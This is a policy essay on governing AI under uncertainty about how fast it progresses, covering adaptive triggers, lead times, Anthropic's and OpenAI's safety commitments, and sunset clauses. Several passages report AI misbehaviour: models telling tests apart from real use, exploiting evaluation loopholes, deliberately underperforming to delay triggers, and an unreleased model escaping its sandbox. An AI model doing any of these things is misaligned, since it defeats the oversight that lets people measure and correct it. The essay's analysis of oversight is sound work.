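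Cheap measures could make things worse by crowding out a stronger one. Suppose a strict law would reduce the loss in the discontinuous world to 40 and has a 30% chance of passing. Without the cheap package, the expected loss there is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82. If legislators pass the package and feel they have dealt with the problem, the strict law's chance might fall to 10%. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. In this example, the package increases the expected loss in the discontinuous world if it cuts the strict law's chance below 16%. If the package instead teaches officials how to write a better law and raises that chance, its benefit is larger than its direct effect.

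There is little evidence about which effect is stronger. California passed a light transparency law, SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The new law may have satisfied people who would otherwise have kept pushing for more, or it may have shown that legislators could regulate AI companies. In Congress, even the agreed measures have made little progress, so crowding out can hardly have done much damage there.

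### Preparing too late and preparing too early

Narayanan and Kapoor would give speculative risks less weight than demonstrated ones. The AI Futures Project compares this to a mistake people made about Covid-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers," who extrapolated the rising number of cases, from "base-raters," who expected things to stay roughly normal because they usually do. The AI Futures Project thinks dismissing speculative risks repeats the base-raters' mistake of treating uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety.

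It also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry that AI will erode social trust, of applying their standard unevenly, since no one has a precise model of that risk either. The criticism is fair, so calling a risk speculative isn't enough to rule it out.

The Covid comparison supports some preparation better than drastic action. Growthers could point to a virus that was already killing people and spreading at a measurable rate. Forecasters can extrapolate AI's capabilities, but this doesn't show whether people will lose control of it. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. People who doubted that swine flu would spread in 1976 were also right.

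The AI Futures Project makes the more modest argument that even a danger 50 years away can justify some work now, since people today wish earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly and built more houses. This argument also applies in a gradual world if AI becomes dangerous after a long period of steady progress.

Leicht raises the opposite problem. He thinks detailed policies for superintelligence were easy to misinterpret and mostly turned out not to apply, because the people writing them knew so little about the systems or the governments that would have to deal with them. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives SB 1047 as an example. The bill would have set legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Ball says these were out of date before the governor vetoed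 the bill. Developers were learning to improve models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses computing power after training.

Ball opposed SB 1047 because he thought models couldn't yet reason well enough to be very dangerous, and he promised to change his mind if that changed. A few weeks after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, he decided that they now could. A year later he supported SB 53. He still defends a "no regrets" approach, because a law locks in its drafters' guesses and is hard to undo.

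Ball responded well to evidence, but legislatures move more slowly than he did. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of SB 53 in September 2025. If METR's current trend continued for the same 34 months, time horizons would grow about 700-fold. The article criticises Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for recommending transparency first and binding rules later while predicting powerful AI within one or two years. A reader of Ball's essay argues that waiting also commits a government to a path, and that AI politics may be much more bitter by the time the evidence is clear.

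These objections, like the history of the encryption controls, are reasons to settle procedures before technical limits. They are also reasons to have stronger rules take effect only when agreed evidence appears. Neither objection shows that a government should skip the cheap measures, which are useful early and go out of date slowly.

### Choices that force a bet

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run, study and adapt it. Stanford HAI argued in a March 2025 submission to the US government that access to open models strengthens the wider AI ecosystem. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on one company's model, they share its weaknesses, just as a single worm could infect many computers in the 2000s because so many ran Windows. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the spread of AI with the skills of a hacker or virologist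 would make catastrophic attacks easier.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, and it expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do. But it doubts that spreading AI helps a government respond to a crisis. It suggests that officials who suddenly had to tighten sanctions on terrorists would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

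Developers can avoid much of this bet by considering what each release adds to existing open models. If a model can do little that those models can't, publishing it brings the benefits of openness at little extra risk in either world. If it has a new and dangerous ability, there is more reason to wait, because a company can't recall the weights once it publishes them. Researchers and small firms lose some useful time during the delay, and whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much damage people could do with the model and how quickly defenders would prepare.

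Licensing would let officials stop a dangerous model before it is released, or even trained. Narayanan and Kapoor object that criminals would ignore the rules, and that keeping expertise inside a few licensed companies would leave fewer people able to do safety research. A government could reduce the second problem by requiring licenses only from the largest developers. The AI Futures Project argues that limits on large companies would even help open models compete with them. But officials would still hold a power that is hard to take away, and it would bring little benefit if progress is gradual.

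Of these measures, a pause is the largest bet on fast progress. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when in its scenario it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan works by slowing research. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if progress turned out slower than the plan assumes, and guessed that its supporters would rather mishandle a normal world than a dangerous one. That preference is reasonable only if the dangerous world is probable enough.

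The losses from a pause also depend on what it forbids. A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice almost nothing in a gradual world, because nobody could build one before 2040. But inspectors can't wait until a superintelligence exists to enforce the ban, so they would have to restrict something earlier, such as very large training runs or the use of AI to automate AI research. Companies also use those to make better medicines and software. A lower limit gives more protection if a jump could come from a model only slightly better than today's, but it also blocks more of the ordinary products that people in a gradual world would have had.

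## Commitments that tighten or loosen as evidence arrives

A government that is unwilling to pause AI development now, but doesn't want to rule it out, can decide in advance what evidence would lead it to act. If progress is gradual and the evidence never appears, people keep the products and growth they would have lost to a pause.

Such a plan has to solve what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed to serious damage if they wait for conclusive evidence.

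Evidence can also go out of date before officials use it. Bengio and colleagues, who covered research published before December 2025, wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of May 2026, METR had published a figure of just over three hours of human working time for tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time.

### Planning to decide later

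River and flood managers face a similar dilemma, and many use adaptive planning. They take the measures needed soon and decide in advance what would make them do more. The Thames Barrier, for example, protects London from tidal surges, but nobody knows how high the sea will be in 2100. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, plans to choose by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the barrier, and to finish the work by 2070. If the sea rises faster than expected, it can decide earlier.

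For AI, an adaptive plan could have five steps.

1. Act now on measures that are cheap and useful at any speed of progress, such as testing and incident reporting.
2. Name the signs to watch. These might include how much of an AI company's research its models do unaided, and how often testers miss faults that colleagues have deliberately planted in a model.
3. Agree on triggers. A trigger needs a level, someone to measure it, and a stated consequence.
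4. Prepare the stronger measure by passing the law and training the inspectors, so that officials only have to switch it on. Health officials could have done the same in 1976 by making swine flu vaccine without yet giving it to anyone.
5. Set a date on which the stronger powers end if the signs have not appeared.

The invented losses used earlier to explain regret can illustrate how much such a plan could help. The core package of research, testing and defences had a loss of 1 in the gradual world and 60 in the discontinuous one, while drastic restraint had losses of 12 and 40. Suppose an adaptive plan starts with the core package and also prepares for restraint, which adds 0.5 to the loss. If progress is discontinuous and the trigger has a probability q of bringing in restraint in time, the expected loss is 60.5 − 20q.

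| Chance that the trigger works in time | Largest expected regret of the adaptive plan | Probabilities of the discontinuous world at which the plan has the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5 | 25% to 36% |
| 50% | 10.5 | 5% to 50% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 3% to 81% |

Restraint has a largest regret of 11, so the adaptive plan is better by that measure even if its trigger works only half the time. Advisers who put the chance of a jump anywhere between 5% and 50% could also agree on that plan. If the trigger works only one time in ten, the plan is hardly better than choosing between the core package and restraint immediately.

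These figures depend on two assumptions that favour the adaptive plan: that restraint works as well when it starts late as when it starts now, and that the trigger never fires by mistake.

### If-then commitments

AI companies also plan adaptively. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

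Anthropic defined the safeguards for its next models in detail, but left those for much more capable models largely undefined until it knew more. This was sensible under deep uncertainty, but it postponed the company's hardest decisions until stopping development would be most expensive.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents from the largest developers. But a law that requires a company to publish its plan doesn't necessarily require it to keep any particular trigger in the plan.

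An if-then commitment usually covers fewer of the five steps than a public adaptive plan. The company chooses the signs, measures them and decides whether it has reached the trigger. The commitment may also include no date or test for removing a safeguard that proves unnecessary.

### Is there enough time to respond?

A trigger is useful only if

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

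Lead time is the interval between a usable sign of danger and the danger itself. London's planners may have decades of lead time. For AI, lead time depends on how fast capabilities grow. A capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

Suppose officials see new evidence today and pass a law that takes effect in 18 months. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, models' time horizons would double five times before the law took effect, a 32-fold increase. If time horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow about 2.8-fold.

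If detecting the sign and passing the law each add three months, the whole response takes two years, during which the time horizon grows fourfold at the slower rate and about a hundredfold at the faster one. The trigger therefore has to be set at about 25% of the dangerous level if progress is slow, and about 1% if it is fast. A government that chooses the wrong level will act very early or very late.

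| Trigger | If capability doubles every year | If capability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the dangerous level | The measure starts on time | The measure starts about 17 months late |
| 1% of the dangerous level | The measure starts about 4.6 years early | The measure starts on time |

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work. If progress is slow, the trigger for government action should be at 40 hours, which public models have not reached. If progress is fast, the trigger should have been at about 1.6 hours, which public models passed in 2025, so the government has already missed it.

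Triggers save the most money if AI progress is gradual, because a government may never have to pay for the stronger measure. But they are least reliable if progress is discontinuous, which is mainly what people want protection against. This weakens the case for relying on triggers alone.

Passing the law in advance helps more than choosing a better threshold. If detection still takes three months but officials can activate an existing power within one more, the time horizon grows only 2.2-fold over those four months at the faster rate. The trigger can then be set at nearly half the dangerous level, which should make false alarms much rarer.

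A trigger could depend on the speed of progress as well as the level of capability. Officials might act when, at the current growth rate, the danger is less than two years away. This works if growth is steady, but if AI starts to speed up AI research, the past rate overstates how much time is left. If capability first doubles in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, models become nearly 100 times as capable in 18 months, compared with 32 times at a constant rate.

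### Triggers in the proposed laws

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The paper calls this delay the bill's biggest problem.

The emergency power lets officials act faster, but they still need evidence to use it. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. If those evaluators are among the measures that have to wait, the secretary will have the power to stop a model well before inspectors are in place to identify the dangerous ones.

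The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. Such a limit could increase the lead time. If it lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to a year, an 18-month delay would matter far less. But it would also hold back useful products, and if progress is gradual anyway, it would either have no effect or delay those products for little benefit.

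In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says the proposal is "built to adapt as the technology changes". She describes its emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This narrow condition limits the harm from false alarms.

Anthropic has suggested a condition at least as narrow. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model's release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If AI progress is gradual, such a rule would rarely block a release. But evidence of an imminent disaster may come too late, especially if the danger arises while a company is still using the model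 privately, before there is a release to block.

### How long detection takes

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. At the rate METR reports, models' time horizons roughly double in three and a half months and more than triple in six. A trigger that depends on these reports could therefore lag far behind the models' capabilities.

An outside review takes longer still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July, or about one doubling later. People inside Anthropic had more information and could have acted sooner, but legislators and the public could not.

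Some tests take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results were ambiguous, partly for this reason. A government that waited for a better trial would face the same problem with the next model.

AI systems can also delay a trigger by behaving differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a trigger depends on one test score, a model that does worse on purpose could delay the response without anyone noticing. Basing the trigger on several signs, including incidents outside tests, makes this harder.

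### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's commitment to pause was in place for about two and a half years. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor describes the old version as a "binary trigger" and the new one as allowing more flexible responses.

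Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. When unsure, it introduced the stricter safeguards, but such weak evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

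Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help once models became more dangerous, but politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. For example, RAND had concluded that the security needed to protect a model from the most capable intelligence agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

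Competition mattered too. One executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the world may be no safer, and the careful company may lose influence over what happens next.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

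Anthropic's reasons support passing laws better than they justify dropping its promise. The company had promised to pause if it couldn't build adequate safeguards, so the difficulty of building them was a reason for the commitment to apply. It also already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. But Anthropic was right that a threshold nobody can measure reliably makes a poor trigger, and that one company's pause would leave the rest of the industry free to continue.

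The new policy relies more on openness. Anthropic publishes goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as firm commitments. It also requires outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. These changes make it easier for others to see what the company is doing, but do less to stop it.

Anthropic lists four versions of the policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Some of the changes may have been minor, and regular updates are part of adaptive planning. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If a company can change its own thresholds, outsiders need to know what the old thresholds were, why they changed, and whether any model was close to them at the time.

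### Triggers that companies have honoured

Companies have acted on some of their triggers. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for the relevant models. It was not certain that the models had crossed the threshold, so it acted as a precaution, which is how an early trigger should work. Anthropic trained filters to check users' requests and the model's output, and to block dangerous material. The company later said it had done this "at reasonable costs".

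OpenAI made a more expensive decision in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking abilities in its own safety framework, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models and shifted resources to safety.

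This is the clearest case of a company slowing its own development after a warning sign, but the threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. An embarrassing incident that everyone can understand may be more likely to slow a company down than an ambiguous test score, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have acted on the score alone.

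Anthropic slowed down as well. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after a series of incidents of model misbehavior. Only months earlier, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. The slowdowns show that companies can do so at least briefly, but OpenAI had released Astra by early November, and neither slowdown shows that a company would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

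The record therefore gives some reason to trust triggers for affordable safeguards and short slowdowns, but very little reason to trust a voluntary promise of a long pause. To keep a long pause possible, a government would have to write the trigger into law and apply it to every large developer.

### Can anyone see the trigger?

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

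If people are safe because AI capabilities are limited, the trigger for tightening a commitment has to fire before those limits disappear. It won't be reliable if the methods behind it might miss the change. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review and, to its credit, did neither.

METR had much better access for its separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic heavily redacted that assessment, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster research could shorten everyone's lead time. But even METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible explanations. A legislator who saw only the conclusions could not judge whether a trigger had been reached.

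Cotra thinks people who want auditors to verify companies' safety promises are moving too fast. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to do well on them. She wants companies to publish the evidence first, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Publishing it would also help solve the problem of moving thresholds, since outsiders could check a model against the old threshold.

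### When to loosen

Most discussion of triggers is about tightening commitments. But if AI progress turns out to be gradual, failing to lift an unnecessary ban could do far more harm than the original delay.

Anthropic loosened a commitment in February because it was hard to keep and other companies and governments had not joined in, not because evidence had shown that the danger was smaller. If the loosening had been planned, Anthropic would have stated in 2023 what evidence would justify ending the commitment.

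Sunset clauses are the best-known way to plan for revising a commitment as evidence arrives. They end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again. In 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, while researchers were still arguing about whether it had worked.

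In both cases Congress could keep or drop the measure without deciding whether the evidence supported it. A sunset clause for AI would be more useful if an independent body had to publish a review several months before the deadline, using indicators named in the original law. Voters could then see if legislators ignored the review.

The time before a restriction is reviewed also matters. Over three years, time horizons grow eightfold if they double every year, and about a thousandfold if they double every 3.6 months. A restriction that was sensible at the start could be far too strict or far too weak by the time anyone reviews it. Annual reviews, with a vote in the legislature every few years, would catch this sooner.

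### Thresholds that rise

A rule can also loosen gradually if its threshold rises. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and the price of that much power halves every year. Training that cost $100 million in 2026 would cost about $6 million in 2030, so a rule meant for the largest companies would also cover small firms and universities unless the threshold rose.

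Whether the threshold should rise depends on why it exists. If officials want to examine the newest models because nobody knows what they can do, they can raise it as older models become familiar. If they set it because models above that level can help someone make a biological weapon, cheaper training increases the danger, and the threshold should stay where it is until better defences, such as screening of DNA orders, reduce the harm such a model could do.

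The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and allows the European Commission to change that threshold. Changing the threshold this way is easier than passing a new law, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby the Commission whenever their next model approaches it.

### Who decides that the danger has passed?

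AI companies know the most about their models, but they save money if they conclude that a safeguard is unnecessary. Officials at a safety regulator have the opposite incentive, because lifting a restriction exposes them to blame. An independent tester has less at stake either way, though its access may depend on the company's goodwill. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor may be reluctant to disagree with a company that chooses and pays it.

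A period without warning signs is good evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed the signs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. Finding nothing should lower that chance to about 2% if monitoring would detect the tendency 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if monitoring would detect it 30% of the time. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are therefore as relevant to lifting a restriction as to imposing one.

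Testers can estimate their own detection rate by training models with known faults and asking colleagues to find them. The result gives officials better evidence than a year without incidents, though it doesn't prove that testers would find a fault nobody had thought of. A law could let a restriction end early only if testers reach a stated detection rate, and otherwise let it expire on its sunset date unless legislators vote to renew it. People who want to end the restriction early would then have to pay for better tests.
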